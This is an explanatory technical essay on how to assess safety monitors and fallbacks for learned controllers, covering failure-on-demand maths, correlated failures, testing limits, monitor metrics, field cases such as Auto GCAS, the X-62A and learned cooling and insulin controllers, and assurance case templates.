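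Unlike a seized valve, a software error does not put the monitor out of action between demands, so the software's probability of failure on demand does not depend on test intervals. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out that a program that fails on a certain input always fails on it, and that the randomness comes from which inputs arrive. For such errors, $H = D \times q$ holds at any demand rate, as long as the demands are separate events. The figure of $10^{-5}$ per hour therefore stands if the 1 in 1,000 describes software errors, but engineers have to add the contribution from hardware faults.

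The product is invalid for software too when demands never stop. A filter that corrects every command, ten times a second, faces no separate demands. Successive steps use nearly the same readings, so a filter that handles one step correctly will almost certainly handle the next. Counting each step as a separate demand, with $q = 0.001$, would wrongly predict a failure every 100 seconds. *Mode (Continuous)*, a glossary entry from the engineering consultancy exida, calls a failure probability meaningless in this mode. Engineers instead have to estimate how often per hour the filter itself fails dangerously.

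### Failures that come together

Even with separate demands, $q$ is easy to get wrong, because it depends on which demands the controller creates. Let $c(x)$ be the probability that the controller creates a demand in situation $x$, and $m(x)$ the probability that the monitor then fails. If the two fail independently within any one situation, the probability of harm in a randomly chosen situation is

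$$\mathbb{E}[c\,m] = \mathbb{E}[c]\,\mathbb{E}[m] + \mathrm{Cov}(c,m)$$

The covariance is positive if situations that are hard for the controller also tend to be hard for the monitor. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives this formula for any pair of ordinary software channels, and reports that experiments have repeatedly found no basis for assuming that separately developed programs fail independently. Two channels that each fail on one demand in 1,000 will generally fail together on more than one demand in a million.

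Suppose 1% of the parcel vehicle's situations are hard, for example because it is raining heavily at dusk.

| Situations | Share | Controller creates a demand | Monitor fails on a demand | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.001 | 0.0001 | $0.01 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Hard | 1% | 0.1 | 0.05 | $5.00 \times 10^{-5}$ |

On average, the controller creates a demand in 0.199% of situations, and the monitor would fail in 0.06%. Multiplying these averages gives a risk of $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ per situation. The true risk is about $5.0 \times 10^{-5}$, roughly 42 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the covariance.

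The formula $H = D \times q$ is still correct if engineers measure $q$ on the demands that this controller creates. Half of those demands come from the hard 1% of situations, so the monitor fails on about 2.5% of all demands. Testing the monitor on randomly chosen situations would give a failure rate of only 0.06%.

Suppose the engineers retrain the controller until it makes no errors in ordinary situations. The number of demands halves, and the vehicle drives noticeably better, but the risk falls only from $5.01 \times 10^{-5}$ to $5.00 \times 10^{-5}$. Because only the hard demands are left, the monitor's failure rate per demand rises from 2.5% to 5%, even though its software is unchanged.

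Halving the controller's errors in hard situations would halve the risk, even though it would remove only a quarter of the demands. The operator could also keep the vehicle in the depot when it rains at dusk, which would reduce service by 1% and make the remaining situations about 500 times safer on average. Whether an unreliable controller is acceptable therefore depends much more on which situations it makes errors in than on how many errors it makes.

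### When training makes the monitor less effective

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) looked for this effect in a driving simulator. They trained a neural network to drive a car through a city and saved five versions of the network at successive stages of training. The safety monitor used a laser scanner and ordinary software to track objects ahead and trigger emergency braking. The researchers ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, then replayed the runs with it, enabling its emergency braking two seconds before each recorded crash. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes it prevented, which corresponds to $1 - q$.

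These are their results for the scenarios with twice the usual number of vehicles:

| Controller version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. An engineer who assumed that the coverage measured with the second version applied to the fifth would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic conditions.

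This result is worse than the one in the two-class example, where removing errors at least did not increase the risk. If training had only removed errors, the number of crashes that the monitor failed to prevent could not have risen, so the fifth version must have made new errors that the monitor could not catch, or driven into situations that the second version rarely reached.

Terrosi and colleagues present their study as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. All their cars were very unsafe, with at least one crash every few kilometres even without extra traffic, and the study covered a single course of training. The monitored car also crashed less often with the fifth version than with the first, so training did help overall. But the setup favoured the monitor, because emergency braking could not cause a crash. On a real road, a controller that learned bold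 but safe manoeuvres might trigger needless hard braking, so training could make the vehicle less safe in this way too.

Retraining the controller does not affect the induction proof, but it can invalidate an estimate of how often a real monitor fails. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must assess the controller and the monitor together after every change to the controller, which is much more work than assessing each separately.

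### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the covariance. Their work began with the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK, in which either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The primary channel had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it was free of errors, so it was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary channel was hard-wired and so much simpler that someone might plausibly claim its design had no dangerous errors.

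Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let $p_A$ be the probability that A fails on a random demand. For B, they do not use a failure probability. They call B perfect if it will never fail dangerously, however long it operates, and let $p_B$ be the probability that it is not perfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. So

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(\text{A fails and B is imperfect}) = P(\text{A fails} \mid \text{B is imperfect}) \times p_B = p_A \times p_B$$

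The last step holds because whether B is perfect is a fact about B as a whole, the same for every demand. Learning that B is imperfect therefore gives no information about whether a particular demand is one of the hard ones on which A fails. The covariance between two failure probabilities arose because both varied from situation to situation, but B's imperfection does not vary. The inequality also covers the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does.

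For a controller that acts all the time and a monitor that watches it, Littlewood and Rushby derive a similar bound on the rate of harm:

$$H \le M + F_A \times p_B$$

$F_A$ is the rate at which the controller does something dangerous, and it corresponds to $D$. $M$ is the rate of harm from anything the controller and monitor share, such as a sensor. With one demand per 100 hours and $p_B = 0.001$, the second term is again $10^{-5}$ per hour. But 0.001 is now the chance that the monitor has any dangerous flaw, so retraining the controller cannot change it.

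The bound depends on several conditions:

- The shared failures have to be small. In the version for two protection channels, Littlewood and Rushby add a probability $C$ for causes common to both, including a misunderstanding of the requirements. With $C = 10^{-5}$, $p_A = 10^{-3}$ and $p_B = 10^{-2}$, the total is about $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Improving both channels to $10^{-4}$ reduces the product to $10^{-8}$, but the total stays at about $10^{-5}$.
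- The fallback must be part of B, because a perfect monitor is useless if the fallback steers into a wall. Littlewood and Rushby also leave out hardware failures, which engineers have to add separately.
- The monitor has to check the right thing. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, an Airbus A300 was stalling when a monitor judged its roll rate of more than 40 degrees a second to be implausible. The monitor treated the data as faulty and triggered a reset that blanked the cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover. It did exactly what its designers required, but the roll was real. How well a measurement indicates danger varies from one situation to the next, so it belongs with the ordinary failure probabilities and not in $p_B$.

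An incident on an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows how easily shared failures enter a design. Two engines stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in charge had calculated the right pump commands but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer was programmed to discard that device's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this rule to prevent false alarms. The rule made the monitor depend on the same faulty assessment of which fuel computer was healthy.

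Simplicity matters because nobody could defend a small $p_B$ for a complex monitor. The evidence for a small $p_B$ is an exact specification, a proof that the software satisfies that specification, and tests without a failure. All three are feasible for a monitor that compares a distance with $v^2/8$, and Littlewood and Rushby think values of $p_B$ between $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-4}$ are credible. A single failure in the final tests refutes the claim, since an imperfect channel is imperfect on every demand, and the engineers must then replace the whole channel.

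A learned monitor does not qualify. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that failures of learned models are so easy to find that a perfect one seems unlikely in any real application. If the monitor cannot be perfect, $p_B$ is 1, and the bound guarantees only that the system fails no more often than the controller does. The learned monitor may still be very useful, but engineers have to estimate its benefit from the failures it shares with the controller. The same applies to a simple monitor that receives its list of pedestrians from a learned network, because the network's errors go into $M$.

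A value of 0.01 for $p_B$ means a 1% chance that the monitor has at least one dangerous flaw, not that it fails on 1% of demands. Every vehicle in a fleet has the same software, so if one has the flaw, they all do. The average risk may be acceptable, but the operator still needs a way to detect such a flaw quickly and take the fleet off the road.

The bound for missed dangers also does not limit false alarms. A faulty monitor can miss a danger only when the controller makes a mistake, so a low demand rate reduces missed dangers, but the monitor can raise a false alarm at any time. Littlewood and Rushby estimate that a monitor is worthwhile against missed dangers if its chance of being imperfect is 1 in 1,000, but that this chance might need to be 1 in a million if false alarms have serious consequences. The requirement can be relaxed if tests show that false alarms are rare or if the response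 to an alarm is milder.

### What testing can show

Engineers can also estimate $q$ directly by testing. If the monitor fails on a share $q$ of demands, the chance that it passes $n$ of them without a failure is $(1-q)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that $q$ is below some limit $q_0$, they need enough demands that a monitor at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

$$(1-q_0)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{q_0} \approx \frac{3}{q_0}$$

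Showing that the probability of failure is below $10^{-3}$ per demand takes about 3,000 demands without a failure. By the same reasoning, showing that the whole vehicle causes harm at a rate below $10^{-7}$ per hour takes about $3 \times 10^7$ hours of driving without harm, or 3,400 years for one vehicle running day and night. One failure in either test would raise its requirement by nearly 60%.

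Splitting the claim between controller and monitor seems to make the task far easier. A rate of $10^{-7}$ is the product of one demand per 10,000 hours and one failure per 1,000 demands. The first figure takes about 30,000 hours of driving without a demand, a thousandth of the driving needed without the split, and the second takes 3,000 demands without a failure. Littlewood and Rushby quote a rule for combining two such claims, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The rule strictly concerns $p_A$ and $p_B$, but here, too, if the engineers are 95% sure of each figure, they can be at least 90% sure of the product.

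However, a controller that creates one demand per 10,000 hours takes $3 \times 10^7$ hours to create 3,000 demands, the same number of hours as before. The time saved comes entirely from staging demands in a simulator or on a test track instead of waiting for them. The saving is real only if the staged demands resemble those the controller would create in service.

Littlewood and Rushby require a valid test to present each kind of demand as often as it occurs in operation, and to include a sound way of deciding whether the monitor responded correctly. They consider testing feasible down to a failure probability of about $10^{-4}$ per demand, which takes 30,000 demands.

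The two-class example shows what happens if the mix is wrong. Suppose the engineers test the monitor on 3,000 randomly chosen situations, about 30 of which are hard. The monitor has roughly a one in six chance of passing every test. If it does, the engineers would claim a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, but in service the monitor fails on 25 in 1,000 demands. With the right mix, half of the 3,000 tests would be hard, and the monitor would fail about 75 times.

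Retraining changes the mix again, but the engineers may not have to repeat every test. If they have measured the monitor's failure rate separately for rain, darkness, crossing cyclists and so on, they can estimate how often the new controller creates each kind of demand and recalculate the average. This works only if the monitor fails about equally often on all demands of the same kind. If the new controller has learned to handle most cyclists and now creates demands only when a cyclist swerves, the old failure rate for cyclists is too low. Tests with the new controller can reveal this if there are enough of them to include the rare kinds of demand.

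### What a monitor gains and costs

A low rate of harm does not show how much of the safety comes from the monitor, or what the monitor costs in service. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for monitors of learned perception. Each compares the average outcome of the same situations under different conditions:

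- Safety gain is the average safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
- Residual hazard is the score that perfect perception would achieve minus the score with the monitor.
- Availability cost is the average mission score without the monitor minus the score with it.

Suppose the parcel vehicle meets 1,000 situations. Without a monitor, its perception network causes 20 collisions, and the vehicle completes the other 980 deliveries. The monitor prevents 15 of the collisions by stopping the vehicle, which also ends those deliveries, and it stops 50 other deliveries unnecessarily. The safety gain is the increase in the fraction of situations without a collision, $0.995 - 0.980 = 0.015$. The residual hazard is 0.005, because five collisions remain and perfect perception would have had none. The availability cost is the decrease in the fraction of deliveries completed, $0.980 -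 0.930 = 0.05$.

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system, which is 0.02 here. A monitor that never lets the vehicle move has the maximum safety gain of 0.02 and no residual hazard, but its availability cost is 0.98.

Residual hazard is the measure to track after retraining. Safety gain is a poor target because it falls whenever the controller leaves less for the monitor to prevent. In the heavier traffic that Terrosi and colleagues simulated, safety gain fell from 0.52 to 0.31 prevented crashes per kilometre between the second version and the fifth. That drop alone could have reflected a safer controller, but residual hazard rose from 0.173 to 0.204.

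The results also depend heavily on what counts as harm. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car whose camera-based neural network had to detect a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. In 53 runs, they disturbed the images with smoke, glare, noise and other faults. The monitor stopped the car if the image contrast was too low or if detected objects appeared too suddenly to be plausible. The researchers scored the monitor first on whether it detected the network's errors in each image, then on whether it prevented accidents.

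| What the score counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

On the first score, the monitor removed three-quarters of the hazard with little loss of availability. On the second, it prevented half the accidents but cut the share of the time the car was moving by 80 percentage points. The losses differ so much because a false alarm discards only one image in the first score but stops the car for the rest of the run in the second. Only about 15% of the runs, or roughly eight, had an accident without the monitor, so the estimate that it prevented half of them is very uncertain. The loss of availability is harder to dismiss because it was measured over every run.

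A monitor can even have a negative safety gain, meaning that the system would be safer without it. This happened in some cases in another test by Guerin and colleagues, in which a drone in an emergency had to choose a landing place away from roads and buildings. The monitor rejected candidate places that looked unsafe on closer inspection. It removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on single candidates, but only about a third when scored on where the drone finally came down, because rejecting a safe place sometimes left the drone with no better option than opening its parachute wherever it was.

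Adding monitors can reduce the residual hazard if they detect different failures. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) combined three types of monitor for an aircraft that lands by camera, including one that rejects images unlike the training data. The combined safety gain was nearly the sum of the separate gains, so the monitors mostly caught different errors. But each added monitor also made the camera system less available, and an aircraft on its final approach can do without its camera for only a limited time.

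## What systems in service show

Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried a monitor that takes the controls from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. This is probably the best evidence from service that a monitor and a fallback can prevent deaths, although they override a human pilot rather than a learned controller. Learned controllers have run cooling plants, a fighter jet and insulin pumps, but for shorter periods or under closer supervision.

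### A monitor for fighter pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects against controlled flight into terrain, which Lyons, Ho and colleagues define as a properly working aircraft hitting the ground because the pilot is unaware of the danger or cannot avoid it in time. The pilot may be disoriented, or unconscious after a hard turn. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, ground collisions account for roughly half of all F-16 losses and 75% of pilot fatalities.

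The designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Air Combat Command says the system should activate only when a ground collision would otherwise occur. Putting collisions last makes sense because a needless pull-up could happen on any flight, while real emergencies are rare.

The system locates the aircraft by GPS and compares its predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the recovery starts the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot abruptly rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity, until it is clear of the ground. The pilot can end the recovery at any time, and a disoriented pilot can also start one by hand.

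Suppose the aircraft is diving at an angle $\gamma$ of 30 degrees and a speed $v$ of 200 m/s. If it pulls $n$ times the force of gravity at constant speed, it loses this much height before it is level:

$$\Delta h = \frac{v^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}$$

With $n = 5$, that is about 134 metres. If rolling upright takes a second, the aircraft sinks another 100 metres first. The recovery can therefore start as late as 234 metres above flat ground, about 2.3 seconds from impact. Starting it five seconds from impact would be safer, but it would interrupt the low-level attacks that pilots practise. A late recovery also depends heavily on the map's accuracy. If the map showed the ground 50 metres too low and the designers had added no buffer, the aircraft would crash during the pull-up.

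Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the count at 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and claims that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain.

The saves are strong evidence that the system works, but they cannot confirm the 98%. Even if it had never failed in service, 12 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure probability as high as 22% per demand (at 95% confidence). Estimating that probability also requires the number of crashes the system failed to prevent. The flight tests before its introduction are more informative, with about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If all of them succeeded, the failure probability in such tests is below about 0.2%.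 But test crews choose their dives, and an unconscious pilot may leave the aircraft in a position that nobody thought to test.

Such a brief fallback is enough only because the pilot who gets the controls back can usually fly well. It may not be enough for a learned controller that has just dived at the ground, because the controller might do the same thing again once it regains control.

### Learned control of cooling plants

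*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a learned controller that directly controlled cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different actions would affect energy use. The system discarded actions with low estimated confidence and checked the best remaining ones against the operators' safety constraints. The local control system then checked them against its own constraints before carrying them out. If the learned controller still violated a constraint, the plant switched automatically to a neutral state, and conventional rules were available as a backup. Operators could also take over at any time.

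Google deliberately confined its cooling controller to a narrower operating range than the plants allowed, giving up some savings. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to around 30%. Google measured the improvement against the plants' past performance, so changes in weather or equipment may explain part of it.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment with a better comparison. A learned controller and a conventional one ran the cooling plant on alternate days for three months at each of two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The comparison included only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and left out the two hours after each handover. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one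 site and 13% less at the other. The conventional controller had been tuned beforehand, so the savings in an average building might be larger.

Leaving out the handover hours makes sense when measuring energy, because the previous controller still affects the plant. But engineers assessing safety should look closely at those hours, since every intervention by a monitor also involves a handover.

The controller had to respect 59 constraints on its commands and 24 on sensor readings. The constraints on commands, such as a maximum temperature setting, were easy to guarantee, because the software never proposed a command that broke them. The constraints on readings required a forecast. Ten neural networks predicted the effect of each candidate command on each constrained reading over the next 15 minutes. If $\mu$ is the average of their predictions, $\sigma$ their spread and $L$ the upper limit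 for the reading, the controller kept only commands with

$$\mu + \sigma \le L$$

This is a thin margin. If the true reading varied around $\mu$ in a bell curve with spread $\sigma$, a command exactly at the edge would break the limit about 16% of the time. The networks can also agree with each other and all be wrong. In 5% of its decisions, or about 14 a day, the controller tried a promising command whose effects were uncertain, to learn from the result.

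The forecasts were a learned safety check, and they did not prevent every violation. Luo and colleagues report that the learned controller met the constraints on readings most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did. They had agreed to permit small violations, which is reasonable when the harm is that a shop gets slightly warm. The conventional parts of the design protected against worse failures. The building's own control system checked every command and could change it. It took back control if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than was tolerable or produced no command, and a person then had to switch the learned controller on again.

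Writing down the constraints was difficult. The building managers could easily recognise a bad situation, but they had never had to list every one in advance. Some constraints contradicted each other, leaving no permitted command. Others forbade things that the conventional controller did routinely, and the engineers relaxed these during the experiment. The recorded violations are therefore violations of constraints that people were still correcting while the plant was running.

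The learned controller also learned to compensate for an inaccurate sensor. The water supply was not supposed to exceed 45°F on the main sensor, but the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher. The controller therefore set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main sensor to exactly 45°F. This saved energy and broke no rule. But if the main sensor had been the faulty one, the same behaviour would have kept the water too warm while every logged reading stayed within its limit. Sensor accuracy matters more when a controller optimises right up to a limit.

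Larger trials do not seem to have followed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still cites these two experiments as its evidence for commercial cooling, and describes them as live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to the one used there. To judge the monitor, we only need to know that the controller was learned, and Gamble and Gao state this clearly.

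### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test new flight controllers. From December 2022, in a programme run with the defence research agency DARPA, it flew under the control of agents that had learned air combat through billions of simulated runs. The programme ended in dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16.

The agents show why performance and safety need separate tests. Defense News (2024) reports that early versions beat human pilots in all five simulated contests, before anyone had trained them to follow safety rules. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe. The team added one before the agents flew the real aircraft.

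The aircraft already had a system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, so its safety did not depend on the agents obeying that rule. According to The Air Current, the system monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said every test had been low risk, meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

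However, limits on the aircraft's own motion do not prevent it from hitting another aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a similar flight test, in which a neural network was to fly in formation. The safety trips confined the aircraft to part of its normal flight range and served as a second monitor. A separate runtime assurance system handled collision avoidance, with a safety pilot watching. In the dogfights, the X-62A often came within 2,000 feet of its opponent, so the people on board and the agents' training must have provided some of the protection. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes an official account that the team trained and tested the agents for collision avoidance "in advance of formal verification methods".

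The AI agents flew 21 missions before the dogfights, and the programme manager said the two pilots on board never had to take control from them. Two weeks of dogfights followed in September 2023, and Edwards Air Force Base says the safety pilots did not have to use their switch to disengage the AI then either. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that, according to DARPA, the agents also broke none of the training rules that protect pilots.

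These reports are encouraging, but judging the monitor also requires the number of safety trips. If the agents never caused a trip, the flights are evidence that the agents were well trained, but little evidence that the monitor would have stopped a bad one. If they caused many, the monitor worked, but the agents behaved less well than the reports suggest. Twenty-one missions without a takeover are also consistent with a takeover rate of up to 13% of missions. The results of the dogfights are classified, so the public cannot judge how well the agents performed.

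A year later, the X-62A carried a monitor that corrected commands more gently, this time with a human pilot flying. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report that it completed all 14 of its test points in five flights in September 2024. They believe it was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale aeroplane. The monitor simulates a fallback, a level 180-degree turn, and blends its command with the pilot's:

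$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{fallback}}$$

$\lambda$ is 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit, and the pilot has full control. It rises towards 1 as the margin along the simulated turn shrinks. In one test, the monitor kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to break through both limits, and $\lambda$ stayed below 1. In another, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards a forbidden zone, but the aircraft kept flying parallel to the boundary, with $\lambda$ close to 1.

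The g-force limit held less exactly. The monitor never commanded more than the permitted 4 g, but the measured force exceeded the limits by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to the delay between command and response. In their model, the force moves gradually towards the commanded value and cannot overshoot it, so the real aircraft probably responded in some way that the model leaves out. The excess was harmless because the aircraft can withstand far more than 4 g. An operator with a hard limit would have to set the monitor's limit lower.

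The tests with several limits at once also show that a fallback may have little room to maneuver. In one test, the aircraft banked to 75 degrees to avoid the forbidden zone. A level turn at a bank angle $\phi$ requires $1/\cos\phi$ g, which is about 3.9 g at 75 degrees. Under a 4 g limit, the aircraft would have almost no capacity left to pull up from the altitude floor.

### A neural network that doses insulin

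Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia tested a neural network that controls an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes. They trained the network to reproduce the dosing decisions of an established algorithm, which predicts blood sugar with a mathematical model and had already been through several clinical trials. According to the trial protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), the purpose was to test whether the network was safe and feasible.

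Each participant used both controllers, in random order, so the comparison did not depend on differences between people. According to the registry entry on MedPath, the sessions were supervised and held in a hotel, with a research pump and a commercial glucose sensor. Outside these sessions, participants used their usual automated pumps. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the network kept blood sugar in the target range for almost the same share of the time as the original algorithm, with much less computation. The reduction in computation could allow such a controller to run inside the pump.

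In the follow-up trial, reported in *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), six adults went about their ordinary lives for seven days with their usual treatment and seven with a much smaller network. Their blood sugar was in range 66.4% of the time with the network and 63.3% with their usual treatment, a difference that could easily be chance with so few people. There were no serious adverse events, but 42 person-days on the network are only enough to rule out rates above about one event per person every two weeks.

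Better evidence for the network comes from comparing its doses with those of the original algorithm. According to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a systematic review, 99% of the network's small automatic doses differed from the algorithm's by less than 0.032 units of insulin. The doses did not differ when blood sugar was below 70 mg/dL, where extra insulin is most dangerous.

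This is a good way to check a learned controller that has a trusted original, but similarity on recorded data does not limit the doses the controller can give. If the pump doses every five minutes, 1% of doses is about three a day, and the 99% figure does not limit their size. A monitor could impose a strict limit by running the original algorithm alongside the network and refusing any dose too far above or below the original's, since withholding insulin can also harm the patient. The pump would then need the computing power that the network was supposed to save. A monitor that needs less computing power could cap each dose and the total over several hours, and fall back to a fixed background dose.

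A network that imitates a known algorithm is also an easy test of the claim about unreliable controllers, because it starts out nearly as reliable as the original. TrialX's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* lists a harder one. Researchers compare the existing controller alone with the same controller plus a dosing component trained by reinforcement learning. Participants use the existing system at home for a week before the researchers study them in a hotel for three days. The new component has no trusted original, so its safety depends much more on the limits around it.

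### Comparing the records

| System | Controller under the monitor | What limited it | Fallback | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Human pilot | Predicted path compared with mapped terrain | Automatic roll and 5 g pull-up | 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved since late 2014 |
| Google data centres | Learned | Operators' constraints, checked twice; narrowed operating range | Neutral state or conventional rules | Cooling efficiency up by about 30% after nine months |
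| Building cooling | Learned | 59 constraints on commands and 24 on readings; the building's own checks | Conventional controller | Energy savings of 9% and 13% over three months; constraint violations about as frequent as with the conventional controller |
| X-62A combat agents | Learned | Over 200 aircraft limits | Automatic stabilisation, then a safety pilot | 21 missions and two weeks of dogfights without a reported pilot takeover |
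| X-62A blended monitor | Human pilot | Limits on g-force, altitude and position | Level 180-degree turn | 14 test points completed; g-limits exceeded slightly |
| Insulin network, hotel trial | Learned imitation of an established algorithm | Clinical supervision | Supervising staff | Time in range almost identical to the original's |

None of these systems combines a poor learned controller, a monitor that works without human help, and long service. Auto GCAS has been in service for a long time, but the pilots it monitors are skilled. The cooling controllers were learned and had a conventional fallback, but an ordinary mistake by one of them only reduces comfort or wastes some energy. The combat agents could have caused a fatal crash, but they flew few missions, with safety pilots on board.

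The learned systems have also run for far too few hours to reveal rare harms. The home trial of the insulin network lasted about 1,000 hours in total, and the building controller ran for roughly 2,200 hours across its two sites. Confirming a rate of harm below $10^{-7}$ per hour would take 30 million hours. A larger fleet would accumulate hours faster, but running more copies of the same machine on the same streets would not show how it behaves in conditions absent from those streets, such as snow.

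Published cases are also a selected sample. Suppose ten companies each try a monitored learned controller for three months, and those that have a serious accident abandon the project without publishing. The published trials will all be free of serious accidents, whether the true chance of one was 1% or 50%. Nothing suggests that this happened with the systems in the table, but most of the figures come from the organisations that built or tested them. Anyone deciding whether a new system may operate should also ask about abandoned trials and why they were stopped.

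Human supervision is harder to correct for, because people may prevent harm without leaving a trace in the results. If supervisors prevent harm in a share $s$ of the cases where the monitor and fallback fail, the observed rate of harm is

$$H_{\text{observed}} = D \times q \times (1-s)$$

With $s = 0.9$, removing the supervisors would make harm ten times as frequent with the same software. Supervisors also reduce $D$ by choosing when the system runs. In the formation flight test, for example, the planners had to prepare every scenario and try it in simulation beforehand. Engineers can estimate part of the supervisors' effect by logging each manual intervention and simulating what would have happened without it. They should also log postponed flights, relaxed constraints and days when an operator left the learned controller off, because those decisions determine which demands reach the monitor.

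## Making and judging the case for acceptance

No monitored learned controller has run long enough for its service record alone to prove it safe. A regulator therefore has to judge an assurance case, which is an argument that combines test results, the proof behind the monitor and whatever service record exists.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such cases for Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory. They build a case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim like "the vehicle stops in time for pedestrians" is too broad for any single test to support, so engineers break it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. An argument is the reasoning by which the narrower claims together establish the broader one, and it usually needs a side claim to justify the step. Suppose the monitor detects every obstacle within 5 metres and the brakes stop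 the vehicle within 4. The vehicle stops in time only if the monitor and the brakes react before it covers the remaining metre, which takes about a quarter of a second at 15 km/h. The side claim is that they react within that time, and it needs its own evidence.

Reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. If the claim is that the monitor detects cyclists, a log in which it missed one is evidence that the claim is false. Learning that all the tests took place in dry weather only weakens the support for the claim. The engineers have to answer each defeater or narrow the claim.

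### The monitor template, claim by claim

The template for monitored systems rests on three claims and a side claim. The worked example uses a learned sensor, such as a network that classifies objects in camera images, but the same structure fits a learned controller.

**The learned part does its job well enough.** The evidence for this claim comes from development, including the training data, choice of algorithm, training process and software tools, and from real and simulated trials. Bloomfield and colleagues give examples, which they call rather speculative, of what engineers could plausibly claim. One is that a tracking system identifies 80% of the pedestrians who are visible for at least a second. Another, based on 110 takeovers in 1.4 million miles of automated driving, is that there would be no more than 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence, compared with about two for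 conventional vehicles in the US. The bound is probably so loose because most takeovers would not have ended in a crash, but it still shows how little such data can prove. A good monitor allows a more modest claim about the learned part, but some claim is still needed because the learned part determines how often the monitor has to work.

The monitor detects when the system is about to leave its permitted region. Bloomfield and colleagues divide the monitor into three kinds of check, which they call guards.

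An environment guard checks whether conditions are ones that the learned part can handle. A photocell can show that it is too dark for a drone to fly, and an ordinary bench test provides the evidence. Subtler changes are harder to detect, and some methods use the network itself. For example, engineers can train a network to output a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1 along with its prediction $P$. During training, they score the blend

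$$cP + (1-c)T$$

where $T$ is the correct answer. Low confidence moves the blend towards the correct answer, which improves the score when the prediction is wrong, and a penalty keeps the confidence from being low all the time. But $c$ is not a probability. Engineers have to find a safe threshold by testing, and find it again whenever they change the network, so this guard depends on the learned part.

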